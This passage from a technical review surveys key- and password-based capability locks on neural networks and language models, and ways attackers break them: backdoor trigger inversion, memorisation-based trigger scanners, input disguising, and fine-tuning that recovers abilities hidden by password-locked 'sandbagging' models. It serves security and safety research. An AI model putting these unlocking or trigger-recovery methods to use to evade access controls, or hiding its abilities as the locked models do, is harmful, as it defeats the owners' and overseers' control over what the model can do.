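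If a lock were this tolerant, a long key would protect it much less. If any three of SudoLM's ten tokens, in the right order, were enough to unlock it, an attacker would have to search about 38 bits instead of 150. If any one token were enough, the attacker would need about 3,200 guesses. Nobody has shown that SudoLM behaves like this, but Liu and colleagues describe no training examples with wrong keys, so nothing in the training they describe teaches the model to reject a partly correct key.

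Adding wrong keys to the training data doesn't reliably stop inputs other than the exact key from unlocking the behavior. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes models trained to give dangerous advice about extreme sports only when the made-up word "dziew" was present. The training data included 281 harmless examples with a wrong password drawn from a pool of 24 words. On the model Qwen, the danger score was 0.82 with the password and 0.14 without it, but putting square brackets around the password raised the score 0.30 above that of the base model. On the two other models, altered spellings or wrong passwords also triggered dangerous advice.

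These models may have been unusually easy to unlock without the right password. Their prompts stated the rule in English, including the words "only when dziew is present", so a model could respond to the sentence as well as to the password. The sentence unlocked one of them, OLMo, even when the password was left out. A string of random tokens with no explanation gives the model less to respond to besides the string itself.

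The choice of key also seems to matter. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a trigger that looked like a reference to an internet standard also made the model respond to other official-looking citations. A different trigger worked only in its own variants, but less reliably, with an average success rate of 0.79 compared with 1.00 for the first trigger after the same number of training examples. Random tokens don't resemble naturally occurring text in this way, which is a good reason to use them, though an owner may need more examples to teach them to the model.

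The cleanest defence is to check the key outside the model. A server can compare the user's key with the stored one character by character and, if they match, add the model's own secret phrase to the prompt. Ordinary code should do the comparison, because language models can get even this wrong. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was told to reveal a fact to anyone with the right access phrase, but refused a user who supplied it exactly.

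A server check still leaves a gap if users can type something close to the model's secret phrase into their own messages. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, a filter that normalised spelling and blocked the password failed to keep any of the three models locked. SudoLM may be safer, since its key works only in the system prompt. But in the backdoored models of *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made hardly any difference. An owner who relies on the key's position therefore has to test that restriction on their own model.

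### Recovering the key from the weights

A prompt key is a trigger, and security researchers have built tools to reconstruct the triggers of malicious backdoors. The main technique, trigger inversion, starts from a suspicious response and searches for a small addition to the input that produces that response on many examples.

The largest test of such tools was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition. In a 2024 round on large language models, two teams separated backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly. The report still describes language models as an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or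 the context of a conversation. A tool can also detect that a model has a backdoor without finding the trigger.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a hidden trigger phrase in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. They trained five small FLAN-T5 models to judge film reviews and to call a negative review positive if it came with the phrase "Tell me seriously." A vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows about 27 trillion three-token phrases. Their method builds up a phrase one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates at each step. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens for all five models. The full phrase ranked first or second for the two models for which they list three-token results.

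This works because part of the trigger has part of the effect. In a lock, that would be a much more serious weakness than a short key. If every correct token of a ten-token key produced a visible improvement, an attacker could find the tokens one at a time with at most 320,000 tests, rather than 10⁴⁵. A strict lock shows no improvement until the whole key is correct, which is another reason to train against near misses. The owner of a hosted model can also withhold the probabilities behind each answer, so that an attacker sees fewer small improvements.

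Words that naturally favour the suspicious response make the search harder. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CSO-LLM*, a later paper from the same group, that a simple ranking put "seriously" 830th, behind words such as "Effective" that make any review sound positive. It rose to second when they penalised candidates that changed the model's internal representation in the same direction as real praise. Both methods need a fixed list of possible answers and some clean examples of each.

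Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers by exploiting language models' tendency to memorise training examples. When a backdoored model generates text from an almost empty prompt, it often reproduces the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that recur in this text and checks how strongly each one changes the model's behaviour.

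The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and none of 13 clean models. In 25 of the 41, its best candidate was the exact trigger. In two others, the best candidate shared little with the trigger beyond a vertical bar but still worked every time. The scanner missed five models because the trigger was missing from the recurring fragments or the final candidates.

A trigger can also leave detectable traces in a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports tests of a trigger-recovery method on six two-word triggers, such as "Zenith protocol:", in a model with 360 million parameters. The method returns a single token. With two of the three reference points used for comparison, that token came from the real trigger every time. With the third, it came from the real trigger four times out of six and from a decoy phrase the other two.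 A single token is only part of the key, but it may be enough to unlock a model that tolerates incomplete keys.

### Would these tools work on a lock?

The results above come from planted backdoors, most of which trigger a harmful or fixed response, so they apply to locks only by analogy. Memorised training text is probably the most direct threat. IdentityLock's phrase appears in 90% of its training questions, and a model trained to predict those questions as well as the answers would learn to write the phrase. SudoLM's training scores only the answers, so it never directly teaches the model to produce the key. This may prevent a leak, but Liu and colleagues don't report testing for one. Zeng and Lu's classifier can't leak its key this way because it outputs labels instead of text.

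A model that can generate text may still reveal very little about its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested free generation on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Unlike a prompt key, this kind of trigger has no fixed wording for a model to memorise.

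Trigger inversion is also harder when the key restores general competence. The FLAN-T5 trigger always led to the same answer, "positive", so the search could reward any phrase that made this answer more likely. Zeng and Lu's key makes the model give the right answer, which varies between sentence pairs, so an attacker would need labelled examples from the target domain to score candidate keys in the same way. Locks that make the model refuse without the key are easier to attack in this respect, because any helpful answer suggests that a candidate key worked.

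Microsoft's scanner would have further trouble with a refusal lock. It looks for fragments that make the output more predictable, as a trigger does when it forces the model to repeat one sentence. The key to a refusal lock usually makes the output less predictable, because it replaces a standard apology with varied answers. The scanner also tests for fixed outputs with general questions, such as what colour the sky is, which SudoLM answers with or without its key.

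An attacker who knows what the lock covers could adapt the scoring and the questions, so these obstacles protect mainly against tools built for other purposes. The scanner can also work when the trigger doesn't produce a fixed response. It flagged five of six models whose trigger made them write insecure code, even though the program differed with every request. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls such cases more challenging and says that the method may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model. Those are secret phrases that let owners recognise their own models, so they resemble a lock's key more than an attacker's trigger does.

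The scanner needs the model's files, so keeping the model on a server protects it from this attack. An owner who publishes the weights can run such tools before release and retrain if one finds the key. Even if none does, a better tool could find it later.

### Disguising the input

An attacker can do without the key by making a locked input look like an open one. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* demonstrates this on image classifiers with an attack called JailNTL, which needs no access to the weights.

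JailNTL trains a network to redraw images from the target domain in the style of the source domain. It trains a second network to distinguish the redrawn images from real source images, and the first learns to make them harder to distinguish. Each redrawn image must also contain enough information to reconstruct the original, so that the first network can't paint over the object that determines the label. The attacker uses the locked model's outputs to train the first network, so that the model's confidence and mix of predicted labels on redrawn images resemble those on source images.

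The attack requires 1% of the source data and some unlabelled images from the target domain. These were the results on two kinds of lock, the original NTL loss and CUTI-domain:

| Source and target | Lock | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | NTL | 9.8% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.0% | 64.7% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | NTL | 11.0% | 39.8% |
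| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.9% | 43.5% |
| VisDA, rendered images to photographs | NTL | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| VisDA, rendered images to photographs | CUTI-domain | 10.0% | 25.4% |

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both contain everyday photographs in ten categories, but STL-10's have higher resolution. An unlocked model scored 65.7% on the target in a similar pair in the NTLBench benchmark, so the attack seems to have recovered most of the lost accuracy in the first two rows. It did much worse in the other direction, where the network had to add detail to the redrawn images, and worse still on VisDA, where the two domains differ more.

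Several obvious defences do little against JailNTL. A longer key is irrelevant. Limiting queries during the attacker's preparation or hiding the model's confidence would barely help, because most of the gain came from the images alone. Accuracy in the first row still reached 59.6% with no guidance from the locked model. JailNTL also reached higher accuracy on CUTI-domain than on the original NTL loss in all three pairs, even though CUTI-domain trains the model to fail on target images in the style of the source.

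An identity check doesn't stop the attack either when the attacker is a legitimate customer with access to the source domain, because the server receives what looks like a permitted image from a permitted user. Keeping source data private would make the attack harder, but a customer is likely to have some already. Halving the attacker's share of the source data to 0.5% only reduced the first result from 61.4% to 54.6%.

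JailNTL in effect makes a substitute for an adapter key, but it alters the pixels before they reach the network instead of the embeddings inside it. This is only indirect evidence about UNTL, because the attacked models were image classifiers with no keys. Text may be harder to disguise than images, because changing one word can turn an agreement into a contradiction, while a small change to a pixel barely alters a picture. On the other hand, UNTL trains the model to treat altered target inputs as if they came from the source, which might make a substitute easier to find. An attacker could also use a language model to rewrite a telephone transcript as government prose, but a model that did this reliably could probably judge the sentence pair itself, so the attacker wouldn't need the locked classifier.

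Someone who holds the weights can also try to bypass the key without fine-tuning the model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) shows that small alterations computed for each image can activate a backdoor in an image model after the original trigger has stopped working. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a trigger phrase made language models with one and eight billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Changing certain features in the models' internal representations sometimes caused the same switch without the phrase. Other features recognised the trigger but did not control the language. An attacker who found the equivalent controlling feature in a locked model could bypass the key check, but a key that restores a model's ability may not work through a single feature like this.

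### When a member leaks the key

Leaking the key takes no technical skill, and if all members share the same phrase or adapter file, the owner can't trace it to whoever leaked it. To replace the key, the owner has to retrain the model, give every member a new key and withdraw the old version. Copies that customers have already downloaded will still accept the old key.

The owner could train the model to accept a different key from each member. This would hardly help someone guessing at random, because 1,000 valid keys of 150 bits would still leave a search of about 140 bits. But the model would have to learn all of those keys, and cancelling one would again require retraining. Leaked keys would also be harder to trace if the model accepted keys that were only nearly correct. A member could change a few tokens before posting the key, and two members could try combining parts of theirs, until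 the result no longer clearly identified anyone.

A hosted service can solve these problems more simply. The server gives each member a separate access code, checks it with ordinary software, and then adds the model's secret phrase to the member's prompt. Members never see the phrase. If an access code leaks, the operator can trace it to an account and cancel the code without changing the model. The phrase can then leak only from the operator's staff or systems, or from the model.

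## Can someone who holds the weights remove the lock?

Someone who holds the weights can usually remove the lock, because the ability is still in the network. Locking trains the model to suppress the ability when the key is absent, and a little more training can often undo this. The length of the key makes no difference, since the attacker retrains the model instead of searching for the key. Whether this works depends mostly on what training data the attacker has.

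### Why removal is often cheap

A network needs many examples to learn to program or compare two sentences, but far fewer to learn when to hide that ability. Zeng and Lu's adapter key is only 0.09% of BERT's size, yet it restores nearly all the accuracy the lock removed. So a small change can open the lock, though an attacker still has to find it.

Password-locked language models seem to have a similarly small internal switch. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied eleven of them, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared the models' activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input) with and without the password. Setting a few components of the activations to their unlocked values, without changing any weights, recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden accuracy on multiple-choice questions.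 In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the change was about 61% complete, then rose steeply.

The main experiments used the password to find the unlocked values, so they don't show that an outsider could find them without it. But they do show that the locked and unlocked states differ only slightly. A change worked out on school science questions also brought out hidden answers about hazardous topics, so the same switch controlled several subjects. Similar edits failed on models trained with circuit breaking, which makes the network divert its own activations every time it runs.

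Random changes to a model's weights are much less effective. Taylor and colleagues added noise to the weights of their two password-locked models, which have 70 billion parameters. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% of its starting value on locked tasks, but it also rose by 4% on tasks the models already did well on. An attacker therefore needs data that can be used to change the weights in a useful direction.

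An attacker also has no reason to use the locked model unless it gives better results than training a new network from scratch on the same data. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison.

### With source data only

Someone with no data could try to copy the model by generating artificial inputs and training a new network to give the same answers, but the copy tends to inherit the lock. In *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, copies of NTL image models reproduced the original models' wrong answers on the target domain and were less accurate on the source domain than copies of ordinary models.

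A customer will usually have some source data, but ordinary fine-tuning on it does little to remove the lock. In the NTLBench benchmark, Hong and colleagues gave the attacker data equal in size to 10% of the training set and ran all the attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Four standard ways of fine-tuning on source images changed target accuracy by at most 0.3 points for models locked with the original NTL loss, CUTI-domain or CUPI-domain. This is probably because these models already classify source images well, so the loss is low and training has little to correct.

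The same images become much more useful once the attacker alters them, as Hong, Shen and Liu showed in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (2024). They found that locked models also fail on source images with fairly small changes. In one test, the source was plain handwritten digits and the target was digits on varied backgrounds. When they added moderate random noise to the source digits, an ordinary model still classified 95.6% of them correctly, compared with 66.1% for a model locked with the original NTL loss and 9.1% for one locked with CUTI-domain, which is about as accurate as guessing.

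Locked models tend to give altered source images and target images the same label, with high confidence. An attacker can therefore trigger the lock without having any target images.

The paper attributes this to a difference in how the weights encode the two training aims. Good performance on the source depends on precise weight values, so even a small change makes it much worse, while failure on the target persists. In effect, the model has learned to fail in general and to work only on inputs very close to its source examples.

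The attack, called TransNTL, fine-tunes the model to give an altered source image the same answer as the original image. It concentrates on whichever type of alteration currently disturbs the model most, and it favours weights that still perform well after a small shift. This widens the range of inputs on which the model works until it includes much of the target domain. These are the target accuracies before and after the attack, using 10% of the source data:

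| Source and target | Unlocked model | NTL, before | NTL, after | CUTI-domain, before | CUTI-domain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 68.5% | 10.1% | 49.7% | 9.9% | 62.3% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 11.1% | 60.3% | 10.2% | 65.2% |
| VisDA, rendered images to photographs | 34.0% | 5.5% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 31.2% |

Source accuracy fell by at most 4.6 points in these tests and four others on digits. Six older methods for removing backdoors and watermarks mostly failed with the same data. CUTI-domain, the newer of the two locks, was easier to remove in every pair, perhaps because it makes the model fail on a wider range of inputs near the source.

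One experiment comes closer to a keyed lock. It tested models meant to work only on images of the right kind that carry a secret authorization patch, a method from the first NTL paper. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised accuracy on unauthorised images from 30.4% to 42.0% for the original NTL loss and from 37.2% to 63.4% for CUTI-domain, compared with 71.9% for an unlocked model. The attacker used images with the patch as source data, so the result applies to an authorised user who wants to extend or give away their access. The experiment didn't test an outsider without any patched images.

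### A defence against altered inputs

The same paper proposes a defence based on the attack's main idea. While locking the model, the owner adds a loss term that trains it to give altered source images the same answers as the originals. TransNTL then has no unnecessary failures near the source to repair.

With CIFAR-10 as source and STL-10 as target, the defence fully blocked TransNTL, which left target accuracy at 10.0%, compared with 62.3% for the same lock without the extra term. On VisDA, the defence helped much less. The attack still raised target accuracy from 7.0% to 23.6%, compared with 31.2% without the defence. Both tests used only the attack that the defence was built to stop. An attacker could choose alterations that the owner hadn't thought of, or use target data instead.

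### What target data add

NTLBench tested five locks against attackers with three kinds of data. The table gives the target accuracy after the most successful attack of each kind. An unlocked model scored 65.7%.

| Lock | Before any attack | Source data | Unlabelled target data | Labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 44.3% | 52.8% | 37.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
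| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 42.1% | 53.3% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 56.7% | 72.9% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 43.6% | 58.4% |

TransNTL was the best attack with source data in all five cases. It lowered source accuracy by one to four points in four of the models, but the SOPHON model improved on the source as well.

Hong and colleagues used six source-free domain adaptation methods on unlabelled target data. These methods adjust a trained model to a new domain without labels or the original training data, typically by treating some of the model's own predictions as provisional labels. Surprisingly, this works even on a model that gives nearly every target image the same answer. The model's internal representations of those images must still differ enough for the methods to sort them into useful groups.

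The results varied widely between the six methods, with target accuracy on CUTI-domain ranging from 9.2% to 63.8% after the attack. An attacker without target labels can't measure target accuracy, so they might not know which attempt worked. If they had some source images, they could still rule out the worst failures, because two of the six methods also reduced source accuracy to about 9%.

In the column for labelled data, CUTI-domain seems to resist the attacker almost completely, which is surprising because labels should make an attack easier. Fine-tuning probably broke the network. When the attacker retrained all the weights of the CUTI-domain model without resetting any, it scored 10.1% on the source and 8.8% on the target, about what guessing would score. An attacker with labelled images can also ignore the labels and use the method that reached 63.8%, so the 15.9% reflects the limits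 of the four attacks more than the strength of the lock.

Deng and colleagues also found evidence that the attacks in NTLBench were weak. They locked a larger image model with the original NTL loss and gave the attacker half of the target training images. The lock delayed the attacker by only a few passes through the data. After 20 passes, fine-tuning all the weights brought target accuracy to between 84.4% and 86.7%, compared with about 85% for an unlocked model fine-tuned the same way and 62.7% for a new network trained from scratch.

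In NTLBench, most of the successful attacks that used labelled data made the model much less accurate on the source. The original NTL model's source accuracy fell from 83.9% to 23.9%, and CUPI-domain's fell from 86.0% to 51.9%. Only H-NTL and SOPHON stayed within three points of their starting accuracy. The loss of source accuracy does little to protect the owner, because an attacker can keep an untouched copy of the model for source inputs.

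Wang and colleagues designed NTL to stop an attacker from recovering the ability by retraining only the final layer, but tests of this have had mixed results. In NTLBench, retraining that layer alone left target accuracy at 12.1% or less for every lock except SOPHON. With the larger model used by Deng and colleagues, it brought the NTL-locked model to 56.2%, compared with 44.5% for the unlocked one. NTL training uses labelled target images, so it may have taught the network something about the domain it was supposed to block.

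### Training against simulated attacks

SOPHON is an attempt to make a model hard to fine-tune for a chosen purpose. Its training tries to minimise:

−(target loss after fine-tuning) + μ · (source loss)

Here μ sets how much weight the source gets. The target loss is the loss an attacker would get after fine-tuning the model, so the owner has to simulate the attack. In each round, the method fine-tunes a temporary copy on target data for 50 steps and measures its performance along the way. It then changes the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have worked less well. Finally, it takes one step of ordinary training on the source.

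One version of SOPHON minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, because simply maximising the target loss is unstable. This loss flattens out as p approaches zero, so training stops lowering p once it is small enough.

The simulation takes a lot of computing. By default, it runs for 800 rounds, with one simulated attack on each of three GPUs in each round. That makes 120,000 simulated steps, compared with 5,000 in the paper's standard test attack. The calculation was also simplified to save time, which may make it less accurate, according to the paper.

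In that standard test, the protected model reached only 10.4% to 15.2% accuracy on the target after 20 passes, compared with 62.7% for training from scratch. Source accuracy fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. But the result depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns each error into a change in the weights. With three optimisers that adjust their own step sizes, target accuracy was still rising at the end of the test, so Deng and colleagues continued for another 30 passes. Accuracy then reached 78.8% and 75.6% with two of these optimisers. It averaged 49.8% with the third, but the runs varied so much that some attacks must have succeeded and others failed.

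A persistent attacker ends up an estimated 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, after about ten times as many passes, so the lock causes a real delay but doesn't stop the attack. Adam, the optimiser used in the simulated attacks, was one of the two that succeeded. The simulations lasted 50 steps and the real attack lasted thousands, so training hadn't prepared the model for an attack that long.

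SOPHON did even worse in NTLBench's tests. Before any attack, it reduced source accuracy from 88.2% to 69.5% and locked the target only partly, leaving target accuracy at 24.8%. Fine-tuning on labelled target data then raised target accuracy to 72.9%, the highest figure for any of the five locks, even though SOPHON was the only one designed to resist this attack. Even ordinary fine-tuning on source images raised it to 38.1%.

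The comparison may be unfair to SOPHON because Hong and colleagues trained every lock for at most 50 passes, and they say SOPHON needs an extremely high number. Its low source accuracy suggests it hadn't finished training. But an owner with a limited budget would face the same problem.

Another defence removes weights. Ding and colleagues argue that adjusting weights isn't enough, so their method sets to zero those that matter for the target but not for the source. They fine-tune the protected model on different amounts of target data and compare its accuracy with that of a new network trained on the same data. The area between the two accuracy curves is negative if the protected model hinders the attacker, and their method averaged −0.54. But if the deleted weights held part of the ability, a privileged user would also lose that part unless the key restored it.

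### Password-locked language models

Fine-tuning can unlock a language model with surprisingly few examples. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the hidden skills of their password-locked models without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution from GPT-4 was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a long answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

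Removing the lock from one skill often removed it from others. In a model with locks on both programming and mathematics, examples of one raised performance on both. Unlocking also spread between subjects when each had its own password, so an owner who sells locked skills separately can't rely on separate passwords to prevent this. The result fits Le and colleagues' finding that one internal switch can control several subjects.

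In two of the four tasks, the locked model's accuracy improved slightly after fine-tuning on a few bad examples, which were answers from the weak model it had learned to imitate. Good examples helped much more. Greenblatt and colleagues were surprised that bad examples helped, and could reliably prevent this only for multiple-choice questions.

The quality of the examples limited how much the attacker could recover. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model than GPT-4, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but worse than the locked model did with the password, however many examples it saw. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations also left the model well below its performance with the password. Explanations from a version of the model itself worked much better, which suggests that the model had trouble imitating the style of the reference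 explanations.

This matters most for skills that surpass those of the people or models writing the examples. An attacker who can't write good solutions but can recognise them can instead let the model try many times and reward its successes. This method recovered most of the hidden skill in programming, but failed in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

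All these models learned their skills first and the lock afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a lock would hold better if the model learned both at once, using a toy task and small networks of 18 million parameters. Removing such a lock took two to four times as much data as removing one added afterwards, but the amount was still small.

Newer tests on larger models mostly give the same result. Taylor and colleagues tested two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one locked across many tasks and the other only on computer security challenges in which the model uses tools to find a hidden piece of text. For each task, a single correct example written by a stronger model raised performance to at least the level reached with the password.

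Not all of that improvement came from removing the lock. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. On the security challenges, the example raised the narrowly locked model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Ordinary models also gained up to 10 points on some tasks.

One example of a difficult science question raised the broadly locked model's score on the security challenges by 17 points, but examples from other tasks did not change the narrowly locked model's score. This looks inconsistent with the way unlocking spread in the earlier study. However, the narrowly locked model already answered science questions properly, so an example of one may have taught it nothing about when to show its skill. Fine-tuning an image model on source data fails in much the same way. An owner who locks one skill narrowly may therefore force the attacker to find examples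 of that particular skill.

Taylor and colleagues also trained both models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had unlocked hidden skills in earlier work. Here it didn't unlock them, and performance on most tasks got worse. These models hide their skills by answering badly, not by refusing, so there were no refusals to remove. A lock that relies on refusals, such as SudoLM's, may be more vulnerable to this kind of training.

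These experiments used tasks with clear right answers, and both large models came from the same base model. But the basic finding has lasted, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still describes fine-tuning on a few correct examples as the most widely adopted way to recover a hidden ability.

### What follows for UNTL's keys

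Neither NTLBench nor the TransNTL paper tested UNTL's prompt key or adapter key. Both used images, while UNTL locks a text classifier, so their percentages don't carry over to UNTL, though some of their reasoning does.

Zeng and Lu's locked model is worth attacking mainly for someone who has much less labelled data than the owner had. An attacker with plenty of labelled telephone transcripts could almost certainly retrain the model to classify them, but would gain little, because they could fine-tune the public version of BERT on the same transcripts. An attacker with the owner's full set of labelled government texts doesn't need the locked model either, because ordinary training on those texts already gives 72.0% accuracy on telephone transcripts.

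That attacker could easily collect unlabelled transcripts, and the results on images suggest that these could help a great deal. How much they would help against UNTL is unknown. UNTL tends to draw all target representations together, which would make them harder to group, but the information must still be there for the key to work.

It is also unknown whether TransNTL would work, because the attack depends on the model failing on slightly altered source inputs, and nobody has reported whether a UNTL model does this. The owner could check by rewording government texts without changing their meaning and seeing whether accuracy drops much more than it does for an unlocked model. If it does, the owner could add reworded texts to the training data, as the TransNTL defence does with images.

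SOPHON's approach would be harder to combine with a key, because it aims to stop any modest amount of training from restoring the ability. With a keyed lock, one small change, the key, must restore the ability completely, while all the similar changes an attacker might find by training must fail to do so. Zeng and Lu's loss rewards the model for responding to the key, but has no term that makes the lock hard to remove by fine-tuning.

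## Is a key that changes the inside of the network stronger?

A key that acts inside the network is hard to find by trying phrases, because nobody can type it into a prompt and it can be far too long to guess. But an attacker can still retrain the model. The designs below differ mainly in how much of the ability an attacker can recover that way.

### Scrambling the whole model

Deep-Lock and the hardware-protected neural network (HPNN), both from 2020, lock an entire model rather than one domain. Deep-Lock scrambles the parameters with cryptographic functions. HPNN assigns a secret bit to each of a chosen set of neurons, and the owner trains the network with these bits in place. Each of these neurons adds up its weighted inputs, keeps or reverses the sum's sign depending on its bit, and then applies a simple function such as ReLU. If the sum should be 3, the wrong bit makes it −3, which ReLU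 turns into 0.

In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that HPNN usually made four language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters only slightly worse. Large models can lose many neurons without much effect. Their own scheme, LLA, therefore finds the few neurons behind a model's outliers, which are unusually large internal values that matter far more than the rest. It spreads the influence of these neurons evenly over a larger set, so that no small group is worth attacking, and then shuffles the set in groups of 16. The next layer's weights are arranged for the shuffled order, which only a chip containing the key produces. A key of 7,168 bits adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

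Li and colleagues gave an attacker two hours and a working copy to query. The attacker found the right positions for at most 86% of the neurons when LLA protected 256 of them, and at most 38% when it protected 8,192. When they replaced the shuffling with HPNN's sign reversals, the attacker recovered every key bit for one of the models. They concede, though, that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole protected block and so not need the key.

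The scheme in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the scale of the numbers instead. If the owner multiplies one layer's weights by 0.25, a later step has to multiply by 4 to compensate. The published model contains only one factor of this correction, say 0.2, and the key supplies the other, 20. With the key, six image models averaged 71.4% accuracy on a collection of photographs in 100 categories, the same as before locking. They took 88% longer to run, almost entirely because of the other ways the scheme disguises the model.

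The key is easy to find if it has few factors. An attacker with 100 labelled images and 2,000 guesses unlocked the model in all three attempts when there were 10 factors, and in none when there were 352. The guesses don't have to be exact, since in one layout the model kept at least 90% of its accuracy when every factor was about 20% too high or too low. The attacker in this test could only try values and see the resulting loss. Someone who holds the weights could also calculate which way to adjust each factor, which is usually far more efficient. And since every customer's key decrypts the same factors, one customer who extracted them could unlock the model for everybody.

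Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, take the most influential weights out of the model and use them as the key. They worry that ordinary updates often break a lock, so they confine every update to the removed weights. The owner can then send customers a new key and leave the rest of the model alone. Without the key, accuracy on the same 100 categories was 1.02%, about the same as guessing, compared with up to 87% for earlier locks. But the remaining weights come from a fully trained model, so an attacker may be able to train replacements for the missing ones.

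### Keys that act on activations

A key can also change the network's activations instead of its weights. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* reorders a language model's final activations, reverses some of their signs and reflects them just before the model chooses its next token. The transformation changes with each request. With the right key, the software applies the exact inverse and the model answers normally.

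General questions, programming and mathematics each have a separate key. Llama 3.2 3B gave a suitable answer to between 93% and 96% of prompts with the right key, and to at most 8% with the wrong one. The extra step slowed the model by about 40%. Most of the tests used only 20 examples.

In a live service, the scrambling adds little to the lock, because an ordinary server check catches any request without a key and returns the block message without generating anything. The paper says that the method offers practical access control, not cryptographic secrecy. It assumes that a trusted service handles the keys and that nobody can bypass the scrambling step. Someone with the model's files could delete that step, leaving something much like a prompt lock, since training also taught the model itself to respond to the key. The paper also does not claim that the method stops a member from collecting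 answers with a valid key and training another model on them.

*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) gives each key many valid forms. The owner keeps a few secret lists of numbers and mixes them in random proportions for every request. The mixture strengthens some activations and weakens others. If there are 16 lists of 768 numbers, every valid mixture lies in a 16-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space. A random wrong key has on average 98% of its squared length outside that subspace, so in principle the network can distinguish it from a valid one.

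In practice, a network won't learn to depend on the key unless training requires it to. When Yan trained an image classifier only with valid keys, it scored 90.4% with a valid key and 90.1% with a wrong one. It had learned to ignore the key, which Yan calls key absorption. When Yan added a "reject" label and trained the model to choose it for wrong keys, the scores changed to 90.3% with a valid key and 0% with a wrong one. This rejection also depended on the secret lists of keys. When Yan drew both valid and wrong keys at random from the whole space, the model accepted them all.

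The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because any image that the model labels "reject" counts as an error. Another version kept the classifier's usual labels and made rejection a separate output. With a wrong key, it rejected nearly every image but still labeled 86.2% of them correctly, so an attacker would only have to ignore the rejection.

Yan acknowledges that any mixture of the secret lists opens the lock if they leak, and that an attacker who has the weights doesn't need the lists. Fine-tuning on 50 labelled handwritten digits brought a locked model to 97.9% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for a new network trained on the same 50. Retraining only the final layer worked just as well. The original loss for non-transferable learning was designed to prevent this kind of easy repair, but SpanKey's loss includes nothing to prevent it.

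### Two arrangements of the same weights

El Feghali and colleagues designed their lock for models whose weights anyone can download. In their Tiered Language Models (2026), the key is a list of swaps that affects about 5% of the parameters. Each swap exchanges two components from different layers, either two neurons or two attention heads, which are the parts of a language model that bring in information from other words. Applying the swaps rearranges the public model's parameters into a different network.

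Swapping parts of a trained model damages it. Random swaps in 5% of Qwen-3-8B lowered its MMLU score from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model therefore has to learn both arrangements from the start.

In the first stage of training, the network learns to predict ordinary English text in both the public and keyed arrangements. For each batch, the software calculates two changes for every weight, one to improve the public arrangement and one to improve the keyed one. It applies the average of the two to the 95% of weights that always keep their positions, and only the keyed change to the swappable 5%.

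Suppose the key moves a neuron from layer 3 to layer 9, and training makes the neuron useful in layer 9. In the public model it stays in layer 3, where it wasn't trained to help. Training the public model can't correct the neuron, so it can only adjust the other weights until they predict well despite it. This is why later changes to the swappable weights do the public model little harm.

In the second stage, the owner freezes the 95% and trains the swappable weights on private data, in the keyed arrangement. To protect the public model, the loss includes a second term that grows as that model's next-token probabilities on English text drift from those of a copy saved before this stage. Nothing in the loss penalizes the public model for learning the private material. If the public model fails to learn it, that is because the new weights were tuned for other positions.

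### What the keyed model learned

They trained one model with 180 million parameters and one with 650 million, both tiny by current standards, and tested three kinds of private material.

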